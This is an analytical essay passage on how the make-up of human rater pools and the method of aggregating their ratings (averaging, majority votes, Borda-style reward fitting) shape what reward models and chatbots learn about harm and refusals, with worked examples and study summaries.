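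*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes experts' disagreement about AI safety in mental health to their different professional frameworks and values, not to demographics. Balancing the experts by age or ethnicity would do little to balance those frameworks.

In PRISM, each person rated their own conversations, so a harsh rating could mean a strict rater or a bad conversation. DICES-350 is much better for measuring strictness, because everyone judged the same conversations. Researchers could also use it to detect different concepts of harm without repeated ratings. About 22 percent of its conversations, or 77, concern race, and careless errors mostly cancel out over that many. Researchers could calculate how much more often than usual a rater calls half of these conversations unsafe, then check whether the same difference appears in the other half. It should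 reappear if the rater has a different concept of harm, and would probably disappear if it came from carelessness.

Homan and colleagues' model allowed raters to differ in how they reacted to severity. Their estimates imply that raters varied about four times as much in strictness as in how much their ratings rose from benign to extreme conversations. But content differs in more than severity, so two raters who react the same way to severity could still disagree about whether racism or swearing is worse.

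Even with these designs, strictness could reflect either a broad concept of harm or a habit of saying yes. Adding plainly harmless items, such as conversations about the weather, would help separate the two, because only raters with that habit should flag them often. Researchers could also give the same raters the HCBS and test whether it predicts their strictness, their reactions to particular kinds of content, or both.

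## How a pool's ratings become a label or a reward

How a developer combines ratings partly determines whether a difference between groups of raters affects the model. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about a coworker who is always late, to read aloud at a staff meeting. One answer supplies the joke. The other, the cautious answer, declines because the joke might humiliate the coworker, and suggests talking to him privately instead. In group X, whose members tend to define harm broadly, 70 percent of raters prefer the cautious answer, compared with 40 percent in group Y. These figures are invented, and the results below are calculated from them.

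The share of a pool that prefers the cautious answer is the average of the two groups' shares, weighted by their size. In a pool that is 80 percent X, it is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40, or 64 percent. In a pool that is 20 percent X, it is 46 percent. The pool splits evenly when one third of the raters belong to X, and above that a majority prefers the cautious answer. Two companies could therefore give raters the same instructions and the same answers, but train one model toward the cautious answer and the other away from it because their pools have a different mix of raters.

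Most real cases would be less extreme. A gap of 30 points is about as wide as the one between Black and white raters over the "lynching tree" conversation, but groups usually differ much less. Rater pools also rarely differ as much as these two. If X and Y were liberals and conservatives, the liberal lean of the pool in Sap and colleagues' first study would shift the share by only 4.5 points. That would change which answer wins only if a balanced pool were already close to evenly split.

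### Averages and majority votes

If the developer keeps every rater's choice, or averages them, the two pools stay 18 points apart. A majority vote moves them further apart. Suppose five raters, drawn at random from the pool, judge each pair, and the developer records only the answer that most of them prefer. The cautious answer wins if three, four or five raters choose it. When each rater has a probability *p* of doing so, the chance of a win is

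10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

This comes to 75 percent for the pool with a 64 percent share and 43 percent for the pool with a 46 percent share, so the gap grows from 18 points to 32. Larger panels widen it further. With 101 raters per pair, the cautious answer would win almost every vote in the first pool and only about a fifth of them in the second.

Majority voting enlarges differences between pools only when raters are fairly evenly divided. With five raters, it widens the gap between two pools if the share who would call an item harmful is between about 24 and 76 percent in both, and narrows it if both shares are above or both below that range. If the shares are 80 and 90 percent, the majority label will be "harmful" 94 and 99 percent of the time. Under majority voting, the choice of raters therefore matters most for borderline content, where people with broad and narrow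 concepts of harm are also most likely to disagree.

The same arithmetic applies to yes/no harm labels. If 30 percent of a pool considers a comment harmful, a majority vote of five raters drawn from that pool will label it harmful only 16 percent of the time. An average would show that a minority objected. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested five ways of combining ratings, including averaging and majority voting, on real data.

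### From shares to rewards

Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one of them:

P(cautious answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_c − *r*_j))

Here *r*_c is the score of the cautious answer and *r*_j is the score of the joke. A gap of 0 between the scores means an even split, a gap of 1 means 73 percent of raters prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 means 88 percent do.

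Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single pair, the best fit is the gap at which the formula's probability equals the share of raters who chose the cautious answer. Solving for the gap gives the log-odds of that share:

*r*_c − *r*_j = ln(share / (1 − share))

The result is ln(64/36), or about +0.58, for the first pool and ln(46/54), or about −0.16, for the second. The signs differ, so one reward model scores the cautious answer higher and the other scores the joke higher.

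The final stage of training can widen this difference, even if the developer didn't use majority votes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a formula for the ideal result of this stage. The formula multiplies the odds that the model gives the cautious answer instead of the joke by e^(weight × gap), where the weight is how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the original model. The table assumes a weight of 5 and a model that was equally likely to give either answer at first.

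| | Pool 80% X | Pool 20% X |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who prefer the cautious answer | 64% | 46% |
| Majority votes of five that it wins | 75% | 43% |
| Reward gap, fitted to individual choices | +0.58 | −0.16 |
| Reward gap, fitted to majority votes | +1.09 | −0.30 |
| Trained model gives the cautious answer (individual choices) | 95% | 31% |
| Trained model gives the cautious answer (majority votes) | 99.6% | 18% |

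An 18-point difference between the pools thus becomes a 64-point difference between the models, or 81 points with majority voting. The first model hardly ever tells the joke, although more than a third of its raters preferred it. A lower weight would give less extreme results. At a weight of 1, a model trained on individual choices would give the cautious answer exactly as often as raters chose it.

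This account is a derivation, and it simplifies real training, in which developers rarely have hundreds of people judge the same pair. A reward model estimates how raters would divide over this joke from their choices about similar ones, so its scores also depend on which jokes it treats as similar.

### What survives a comparison

A rater's strictness affects scores and yes/no labels but cancels out when the same rater compares two answers. In the multilevel model that Saakyan and colleagues used, strictness shifts all of a rater's scores by the same amount, so subtracting one score from another removes it.

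Suppose Ana and Beth, the invented raters whose strictness was +0.5 and −0.3, rate a sarcastic reply with an average harm score of 3.0 and a blunt reply with an average of 2.5. Ana gives the replies 3.5 and 3.0, while Beth gives them 2.7 and 2.2. If the developer counts a score of 3 or more as harmful, Ana has flagged both replies and Beth neither. But both rate the sarcastic reply as half a point more harmful, so they would make the same choice if asked to compare the two.

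Strictness cancels out only when the same person judges both answers. If Beth scored only the sarcastic reply (2.7) and Ana only the blunt one (3.0), the developer would wrongly conclude that the blunt reply was worse. When developers build preference data by comparing different people's scores, differences in the raters' strictness therefore affect the data.

A rater-by-content interaction doesn't cancel in the same way. Lena and Nina, the equally strict raters with opposite views of racism and swearing, would disagree every time they compared a racist answer with one that contained swearing. Their differences would cancel only if both answers contained the same kind of content, such as racist jokes.

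How broadly raters define harm also matters when they choose between a mildly harmful but useful answer and a refusal. Assume that raters weigh the usefulness of the joke about the late coworker against its harm, and that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. In group X, where 70 percent prefer the cautious answer, the joke's harm then outweighs its usefulness by 0.85. In group Y, where 40 percent prefer the cautious answer, usefulness outweighs harm by 0.41. If both groups put the usefulness at 1, X puts the harm at 1.85 and Y puts it at 0.59, so their opposite preferences come only from how much harm they see. Raters who defined harm so narrowly that they saw none in the joke would choose the cautious answer 27 percent of the time.

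A broad concept of harm raises a rater's harm score for the joke but not for the refusal, because a refusal contains little that would count as harmful even under a broad concept. A habit of saying yes, by contrast, cancels out when the two answers are compared. If both answers are clearly harmful, such as two sets of instructions for making a bomb, raters with broad and narrow concepts will both count the harm in each, so breadth should make little difference.

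The result also depends on the question raters are asked. Anthropic's raters chose the more harmful of two replies, so usefulness wasn't supposed to count. Someone with a narrow concept of harm who sees none in either reply might choose at random. Suppose that, when asked only about harm, 80 percent of broad-concept raters pick the joke as the more harmful reply and narrow-concept raters split evenly. A pool with 80 percent broad-concept raters would then pick the joke 74 percent of the time, and a pool with 20 percent would pick it 56 percent of the time. The reward model would penalize the joke more strongly if trained on the first pool, but neither pool would make it prefer the joke. If raters are instead asked which reply is better overall, narrow-concept raters can reverse the result, because they choose the joke for its usefulness.

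Forcing raters to choose one answer can also hide agreement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reports that more than one answer reached the threshold for majority support on 79 percent of its prompts. If raters had to pick a single winner for each of these prompts, at least one answer that most of them accepted would count as a loser.

### More than two answers

A reward model can exactly match the pool's preferences between two answers, but with three answers it sometimes can't. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied choices that depend on "hidden context", meaning something that affects the raters but that the reward model never sees. A rater's concept of harm is one example, since developers usually pool choices anonymously. They proved that the reward model then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by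 the average probability that a rater prefers it to another candidate answer.

The next example uses the numbers from an example about favorite colors in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025). Five raters compare three answers to the request for a joke: the joke alone, the joke with a warning that it might hurt the coworker, and a refusal. Three raters have narrow concepts of harm and rank the joke alone first, the joke with a warning second, and the refusal last. The other two have broad concepts and rank the joke with a warning first, the refusal second, and the joke alone last. The table shows how many raters prefer each answer to each of the others.

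| | Over the joke alone | Over the joke with a warning | Over the refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke alone | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Joke with a warning | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| Refusal | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

The joke with a warning has the highest total and so gets the highest reward, even though three of the five raters like the joke alone best. Solving the Bradley-Terry equations gives the joke alone a score 0.31 lower than the joke with a warning, so the reward model predicts that 58 percent of raters prefer the joke with a warning to the joke alone, when only 40 percent do. It makes this error because it has to fit three pairs of answers with one score per answer, and the unanimous preference for the joke with a warning over the refusal raises that answer's score.

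The result isn't necessarily wrong, because the joke with a warning is nobody's last choice, while the joke alone is the last choice of both broad-concept raters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes the Borda rule as favoring broadly acceptable answers over those that some people love and others hate, and critics complain that this rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly criticizes the rule because it can give too little weight to a majority's strong preference. For harm ratings, the rule may let a minority with broad concepts of harm make a model somewhat more careful than most of its raters would like, as long as the majority finds the careful answer tolerable.

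The winner also depends on which answers the developer shows to raters. The joke with a warning gets much of its total by beating the refusal. In this example, it wins only if refusals make up more than 20 percent of the answers in the comparisons. With fewer, the joke alone would win, even if no rater changed their mind. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example in which raising one answer's frequency from 2 to 4 percent changes which of the *other* two ranks higher. They also show that direct preference optimization, the shortcut that skips the reward model, has the same problem because it also follows the Borda count. Near-duplicates can have a similar effect. A chatbot that often words the same refusal in slightly different ways could add many refusals to the data, and the reward model would treat each as a separate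 answer.

If developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, it instead ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. The joke alone beats both other answers by three votes to two, so it would come first. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many prominent developers do reduce their data to majority votes. This data-processing decision could therefore determine whether a model adds warnings.

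Most pairs may also have only one rater. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that in this case the reward model does respect pairwise majorities. But the majority for such a pair may be just the one person who judged it, so the model may still not follow the pool as a whole.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three narrow-concept raters falsely ranked the refusal above the joke with a warning, the total for the joke with a warning would fall from 7 to 4 and their favorite would win. Raters who work for an AI company seldom know how it will use their choices, so misreporting may matter more in feedback from users who want to change a chatbot's behavior.

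The theorem assumes unlimited data and a score for each answer that can be adjusted independently of the others. Real reward models use the same parameters to score every answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees which is better. The Borda count therefore indicates how reward models tend to rank answers, but a particular model may rank them differently.

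### Strong and weak preferences

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. A rater who thinks a joke is deeply cruel and one who finds it slightly tasteless each contribute a single choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money.

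Averaging numerical ratings of each answer's quality would avoid this, because raters who care more can give more extreme ratings. But numerical ratings also reflect how strict each rater is. A developer has to choose between a format that records both strength of feeling and strictness and one that removes most of both.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much this loss of information can reduce the benefit users get from a model. They define distortion as the average user's benefit from the best possible model divided by their benefit from the trained model. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the average user gets half the benefit they could have had. They model each person's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, where a number β describes how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more.

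Suppose β is 5 and benefits run from 0 to 1. One fifth of users get a benefit of 1 from the cautious answer and nothing from the joke. The other four fifths get 0.1 from the joke and nothing from the cautious answer. The first group nearly always chooses the cautious answer. The second group, which only slightly prefers the joke, chooses the cautious answer 38 percent of the time. The combined choices split almost evenly, so the reward model gives the two answers practically the same score. Yet the average benefit of the cautious answer is 0.20, two and a half times the joke's 0.08.

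This example is close to the worst case. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is 2.53 when β is 5. For standard training without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the guarantee is worse than this but no worse than its square, or 6.42. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lower figure. It doesn't give each answer a score, and instead looks for a mixture of answers that raters prefer at least half the time, on average, to any other mixture the developer allows. In the example with five raters, it would always give the joke alone, which beats both rivals. A better guarantee for the worst case is therefore not necessarily better for people with broad concepts of harm.

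Gölz and colleagues found that, with the drift penalty, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β. Haghtalab, who worked on that paper, also worked on a later one with Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compared and the answers that the model tends to give before this training. When the two match, standard training comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. Disagreement between raters still causes some loss, but on this analysis it doesn't cause the most extreme losses. A developer can reduce the risk of extreme loss by having raters compare answers from the model it is about to train.

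It would also help to know more about who made each choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes results showing that if raters' preferences have a fairly simple structure, two comparisons per rater instead of one can be enough to identify the types of rater in a pool and how strong each type's preferences are.

### Tests of the theory

Researchers have tested parts of this theory, but mostly not on harm ratings from different groups of people. Siththaranjan and colleagues first ran a simulation in which some options had the same value for everyone, while others were worth a great deal to half the raters and nothing to the rest. The learned scores closely matched the Borda count. The reward model ranked the divisive options below many that everyone agreed on, even though the divisive options had a higher average value.

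The researchers then trained a reward model on the data from Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant. Half of the comparisons came from raters judging helpfulness and half from raters judging harmlessness, and the training data didn't show which was which. They tested the model on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

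| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model trained on both sets of choices fell between the models trained on each set alone, as one would expect from pooling the shares of raters who made each choice. However, these raters disagreed because they had answered different questions. Raters who answer the same question but define harm differently would probably disagree much less, so mixing their choices should have a smaller effect.

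Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer. The range is wide if the data conflict and narrow if they agree. In one version, judging answers by the bottom of this range reduced the preference for harmful answers from 32 to 13 percent, with no loss of helpfulness. With a mixed pool of raters, this approach would give something like a veto to those who object most, so the model would tend to learn the broadest concept of harm in the pool.

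Shirali and colleagues applied the Borda count to a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They used the answers to estimate the preferences of Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, and calculated the comparisons between options rather than collecting them from people. The Borda count put the third of the four options first, although that option wasn't any group's favorite. A modest change in how often each option appeared in the comparisons changed the winner.

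Other experiments looked at what happens to minorities among raters. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) reports that a single reward model trained on data dominated by one group failed to capture the preferences of the smaller group. For yes/no and category labels, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined a dataset of social media posts, each classified by three people. Models trained on the majority's label were overconfident about posts on the border between hateful and offensive, where the raters often disagreed. With only three raters per post, the researchers couldn't distinguish real differences in what people consider hateful or offensive from careless mistakes. They hypothesize that reward models have the same overconfidence problem.

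Losses in practice may be far smaller than the worst cases in the theory. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured distortion with ratings they had held back. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28, so it got 78 percent of the benefit it could have had. A method that can choose differently for different groups reduced the distortion to 1.08, which raised the benefit to 93 percent. A chatbot could use such a method to apply a broader concept of harm for some users than for others, but only with information about which groups they belong to. Losses could also be larger for harm than for coffee, because people may disagree about it more strongly.

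## What models learn from different groups' ratings

Ali and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether a model learns its raters' concept of harm. They trained separate copies of the same models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black people. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings wrote slightly less toxic answers than models trained on men's. The models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings used ratings of qualities other than toxicity, so the experiment doesn't show whether political differences over harm affect a model's answers.

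### How the groups rated the same chatbot

The researchers recruited 1,095 people on Prolific, about half in the US and half in Germany. Each person rated five answers from an uncensored chatbot on toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, helpfulness and sensitivity (being thoughtful, encouraging and open). This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three raters per answer. All the prompts concerned gender, such as a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". To vary the answers, the researchers told the chatbot to reply in different ways, for instance as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

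The table gives each group's odds of choosing a higher rating relative to the comparison group, taken from the paper's regression tables.

| Quality | Men (relative to women) | Conservatives (relative to liberals) | Black raters (relative to white raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.82 | 0.94 (not significant) | 1.02 (not significant) |
| Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 1.04 (not significant) | 1.00 (not significant) |
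| Emotional awareness | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.27 | 1.44 |
| Sensitivity | 1.07 (not significant) | 1.28 | 1.58 |

Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18 percent lower than women's, though the paper describes this as men rating the answers 18 percent less toxic. If 40 percent of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 35 percent of men would. This gap is roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, about a third of the gap between American women and men on the HCBS.

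Conservatives' and liberals' toxicity ratings did not differ detectably, which is surprising for prompts about gender. One reason may be that the answers took opposing points of view. If liberals objected more to the answers that favored patriarchy and conservatives objected more to some of the others, the differences would cancel out. The result is also consistent with a modest political gap, possibly as large as the one between men and women, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the conservatives' odds ratio runs from about 0.79 to 1.12.

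### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using versions without the usual safeguards. In each comparison, both groups supplied the same number of ratings, so neither model had more training data. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and judged whether each answer was emotionally aware.

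| Ratings used in training | Groups compared | Difference in the quality rated | Difference in the other quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Women minus men | −0.035 | Not significant (p = 0.86) |
| Emotional awareness | Liberals minus conservatives | +0.049 | Not significant (p = 0.50) |
| Emotional awareness | White minus Black raters | +0.046 | Not significant (p = 0.88) |

Only the first comparison used ratings of harm. The liberal and conservative models didn't differ in toxicity, but they were trained on ratings of emotional awareness, so we can infer little about what they would have learned from toxicity ratings.

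Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242 compared with no training. Switching from men's ratings to women's made about a seventh as much difference. Few developers would hire only men or only women as raters, and if the effect is proportional to the share of raters who are women, raising that share from 50 to 75 percent would lower the score by only about 0.009.

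Women and men may have ranked some answers differently, which could explain why their ratings produced different models. Women's greater strictness should have had little effect by itself, because the researchers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model only on choices between pairs of answers, so strictness should largely cancel out. Less consistent ratings from men probably aren't the explanation either, since women agreed with one another about toxicity as much as men did (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 for both).

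The difference could also be due to chance, because each person rated five answers drawn at random, so the women and men rated partly different sets. Models trained on ratings from two random halves of the women would also have differed slightly, and the researchers do not report that comparison. The effect was consistent across the seven models, but this is weaker evidence against chance if all seven learned from the same two sets of ratings, as they probably did.

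The political result is similarly puzzling, because conservatives were more likely than liberals to call an answer emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings showed less emotional awareness. Perhaps raters who give most answers a high score leave fewer clear differences for a model to learn from. The same could be true of the Black raters, whose ratings were higher still. These two comparisons also rest on less data. The sample included 208 conservatives and 138 Black participants, so with five answers each, they supplied at most 1,040 and 690 ratings of emotional awareness, respectively.

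The researchers chose these comparisons because the groups' ratings already differed. That is a sensible way to test whether a difference in ratings carries over to the trained models, but it can't show how often different groups of raters produce different models. The focus on gender may also have made the contrast between women and men larger than it would be for other content.

Another problem is that the AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, applies its own concept of toxicity. Two human experts checked 50 of its judgments and agreed with 85 percent on average, which suggests that the scores are reasonable overall. But a model could reproduce men's judgments perfectly and still get a worse score because the judge's concept is closer to women's. The scores can therefore show that the two models behave differently, but not that either has learned its raters' concept. New groups of women and men could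 test this by rating both models' answers. If each group preferred the model trained on ratings from its own sex, the models would have learned something specific to each group.

### Keeping or discarding disagreement

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of combining the toxicity ratings. The training sets differed in size because some methods reduce all of an answer's ratings to one label and another discards most answers. The label counts below are calculated from the paper's totals.

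| Method | Labels | Change in toxicity compared with no training |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater chosen at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | About 260 | −0.039 |

The method that used only unanimous answers may have performed poorly mainly because it had few labels, rather than because of disagreement. Raters gave different scores to about 85 percent of the answers, so this method had less than a twentieth as many labels as the first method.

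The comparison between averaging and majority voting is fairer, because both produce one label per answer. Averaging did considerably better. The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information, which majority voting suppresses. Random error could explain the result just as well, because averaging reduces individual errors whether or not the raters have different concepts of harm. With three raters and a five-point scale, all three will often choose different ratings. The researchers broke such ties at random, so the "majority" label was then one person's rating, which would explain why majority voting barely beat choosing a rater at random.

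The experiment also didn't test the prediction that majority voting widens the gap between models trained on different pools. Testing it would require applying each method separately to women's and men's ratings and comparing the resulting models. The experiment measured how far toxicity fell, and the method that lowers toxicity most may not be the one that best reflects the raters' views.

Reducing the five-point ratings to yes or no weakened the effect from −0.242 to −0.198. The researchers converted existing ratings and dropped the neutral ones, so this version had less data, and nobody was asked a yes/no question. The training method mattered more than any of the group differences. When models learned from ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimization reduced toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.020 for group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

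### Changing the mix of opinions

Developers usually combine ratings from people in several groups, so it matters how the mix affects the model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this with political and social opinions instead of harm ratings. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups gave different answers, such as 200 questions that divided Democrats and Republicans. They then built eleven training sets, raising one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, and trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on them.

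The models generally exaggerated the imbalance in their training answers. If 70 percent of those answers were Democratic, for example, a model would give the Democratic answer on more than 70 percent of the questions where it gave either party's answer. This fits the earlier calculation that training can turn a modest majority among raters into a much larger one in a model's behavior. Models that reasoned before answering stayed much closer to the original proportions.

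The imbalance also spread to questions that the training data didn't cover, although the effect was smaller and leveled off when either group supplied more than about 70 percent of the answers. Raters' opinions could therefore influence how a model handles content that none of them has judged. Ali and colleagues found no such spread between toxicity and emotional awareness, but these are different qualities, and the differences between groups were small to begin with.

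Real rater pools would rarely produce effects this large. Liu and colleagues used each group's majority answer for the whole group, as if all Democrats agreed. In the invented example of the joke about a late coworker, replacing one group entirely with the other would change the share of cautious choices by 30 points, compared with 100 points in this experiment.

### Whose opinions reward models share

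If raters' opinions pass into reward models, it might be possible to identify the raters from a model's scores. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) measured how closely the scores of seven open reward models matched the opinions of different groups. Each model scored every possible answer to a survey question. Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if they were the shares of a population choosing each answer, and compared them with the percentages for real groups. An alignment of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

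How well a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on the model. For participants in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated their own chatbot conversations, alignment ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the order of groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar from model to model. On American opinion surveys covering 60 groups, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, and it was higher for political parties (0.83) and income groups (0.91). The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and did worse for some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

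Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a group hardly helped it match that group, and most models matched better without the instruction. The models also differed in whether they gave higher scores to stereotyped answers. A developer therefore can't assume that a short description of the intended users will correct a reward model's biases.

These results don't show that the raters caused the skew. Raters on crowd platforms tend to be more liberal and better educated than the American public. If the models had simply picked up these raters' opinions, they would probably match educated liberals best, not Southerners with less schooling. At least one of the seven models, Starling, learned from AI feedback instead of human choices. When models trained on different kinds of feedback rank groups in a similar order, a shared cause such as similar pretraining text is at least as plausible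 an explanation as the raters' opinions.

Part of the pattern may come from how alignment is measured. Suppose a reward model scores the two answers to a question equally, which converts to 50 percent each. Its alignment would be 0.95 with a group that divides 55 to 45 and only 0.60 with a group that divides 90 to 10. Groups whose members disagree with one another would therefore appear better represented than groups with strong shared views, such as people at the political extremes. Elle's results don't rule this out. One check would be to rank the groups by their alignment with a model that gives every answer the same score.

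### The base model's influence

Reward models usually start as language models already trained on huge amounts of text. To test how much this starting point matters, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on the same human and AI preferences with the same settings, but started some from Google's Gemma and others from Meta's Llama.

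The researchers asked each reward model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Reward models built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", and those built on Llama to words about individual freedom and success. The base models showed the same difference before any reward training, so it can't have come from the raters.

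Among ten leading reward models built by other developers, those based on Gemma also ranked words about care higher than those based on Llama did. Care is the moral concern most closely related to harm, so pretraining could plausibly affect how a reward model judges harm as well. But one-word answers to a general question are very different from judgments about whether a particular reply is harmful, and the comparison of these ten models didn't hold the training data constant.

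More preference data reduced the difference. With about 100,000 pairs of answers, the Gemma and Llama versions had largely converged on these two kinds of words. Reward models based on Qwen, a Chinese model, still differed from both at that point. Another developer's Gemma and Llama reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve more of the original model. A small set of ratings, like the few thousand that Ali and colleagues collected for each quality, is therefore unlikely to erase what a model learned in pretraining.

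This undermines attempts to infer a rater pool's views from one finished model, but not the comparison of women's and men's ratings. Each pair of models in that comparison started from the same base, so the base should have contributed much the same to both and can't easily explain the difference between them.

*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances during training and found that supervised fine-tuning largely set their values. In this stage, which comes between pretraining and preference training, a model imitates example answers. Training on widely used preference datasets then changed the models' values very little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar values. Artificial data with a wider gap between the values in the two answers could shift the models' own.

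Liu and colleagues found that a model can keep a political leaning even after training on balanced preference data. They first used supervised fine-tuning to give models different political leanings, then applied direct preference optimization with equal numbers of Democratic and Republican answers. The models stayed close to their earlier leanings. A strongly Democratic model returned to the middle only when a clear majority of the answers in the new data were Republican. By contrast, a second round of supervised fine-tuning could remove the leaning with a roughly balanced mix. Someone who saw only the final model and its balanced preference data could easily attribute the leaning to the wrong training stage.

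A model can also inherit opinions from another model. When Liu and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate the ones with political leanings, the smaller models picked up those leanings even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. A model trained on another company's chatbot answers might therefore reflect the choices of raters its developer never hired.

### Conflicting preferences about refusals

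Preferences about harm also differ between datasets. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looked for features that predict which answer people choose in seven datasets. The datasets included Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and LMArena, where members of the public compare chatbots. The table shows how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, adjusted for length.

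| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 |
| PRISM | Uses a neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |

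Anthropic's crowd workers and LMArena's users were in different situations, so their ratings don't show that the workers had broader concepts of harm. Many of Anthropic's workers had instructions to provoke bad behavior and identify the more harmful reply. LMArena's users choose the answer they like better, often to a request they want fulfilled. The prompts and chatbots also differed. The same person might vote against a refusal on LMArena and identify the compliant answer as more harmful in Anthropic's project.

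How developers generate answers also affects which preferences a dataset can record. Participants in PRISM and a newer dataset, Community Alignment, got the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and often differed in tone or in whether the model engaged with the topic at all. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers reflecting different values, and these differed more in what they recommended. A group of raters with strong views about refusals would have more chance to express them in PRISM.

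Even a clear preference in the data may not reflect the raters' values. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, although three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at the conversations and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what people had asked. A reward model might still learn to penalize the topic in general, and an observer might wrongly infer that the raters were hostile to environmentalism.

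Changing only the raters' choices, while keeping the prompts, answers and base model the same, gives much clearer evidence that those choices affect what a reward model learns. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena's data and found that it preferred safe answers only 8.9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They then reversed the choices in up to 1,000 comparisons where users had most clearly favored an unsafe answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on the changed data preferred the safe answer 46.2 percent of the time, with no significant loss on other tests. Replacing some raters with others would rarely reverse so many choices, because even groups that disagree on average make many of the same choices.

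## Written definitions, weighted pools and AI raters

To reduce the influence of whoever happens to be in a rater pool, developers can give raters a written definition of harm, change how much each group's judgments count, predict each person's ratings separately, or use AI models as raters. But someone still has to decide how broadly to define harm, whether by writing the definition, setting the weights or choosing the AI model.

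### Raters' own views and written rules

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of using raters. In descriptive rating, people give their own view, and the results resemble an opinion survey. In prescriptive rating, they apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it. Two people who give their own views may disagree because they have different concepts of harm. If two people applying the same rule disagree, either one of them has made a mistake or the rule is unclear.

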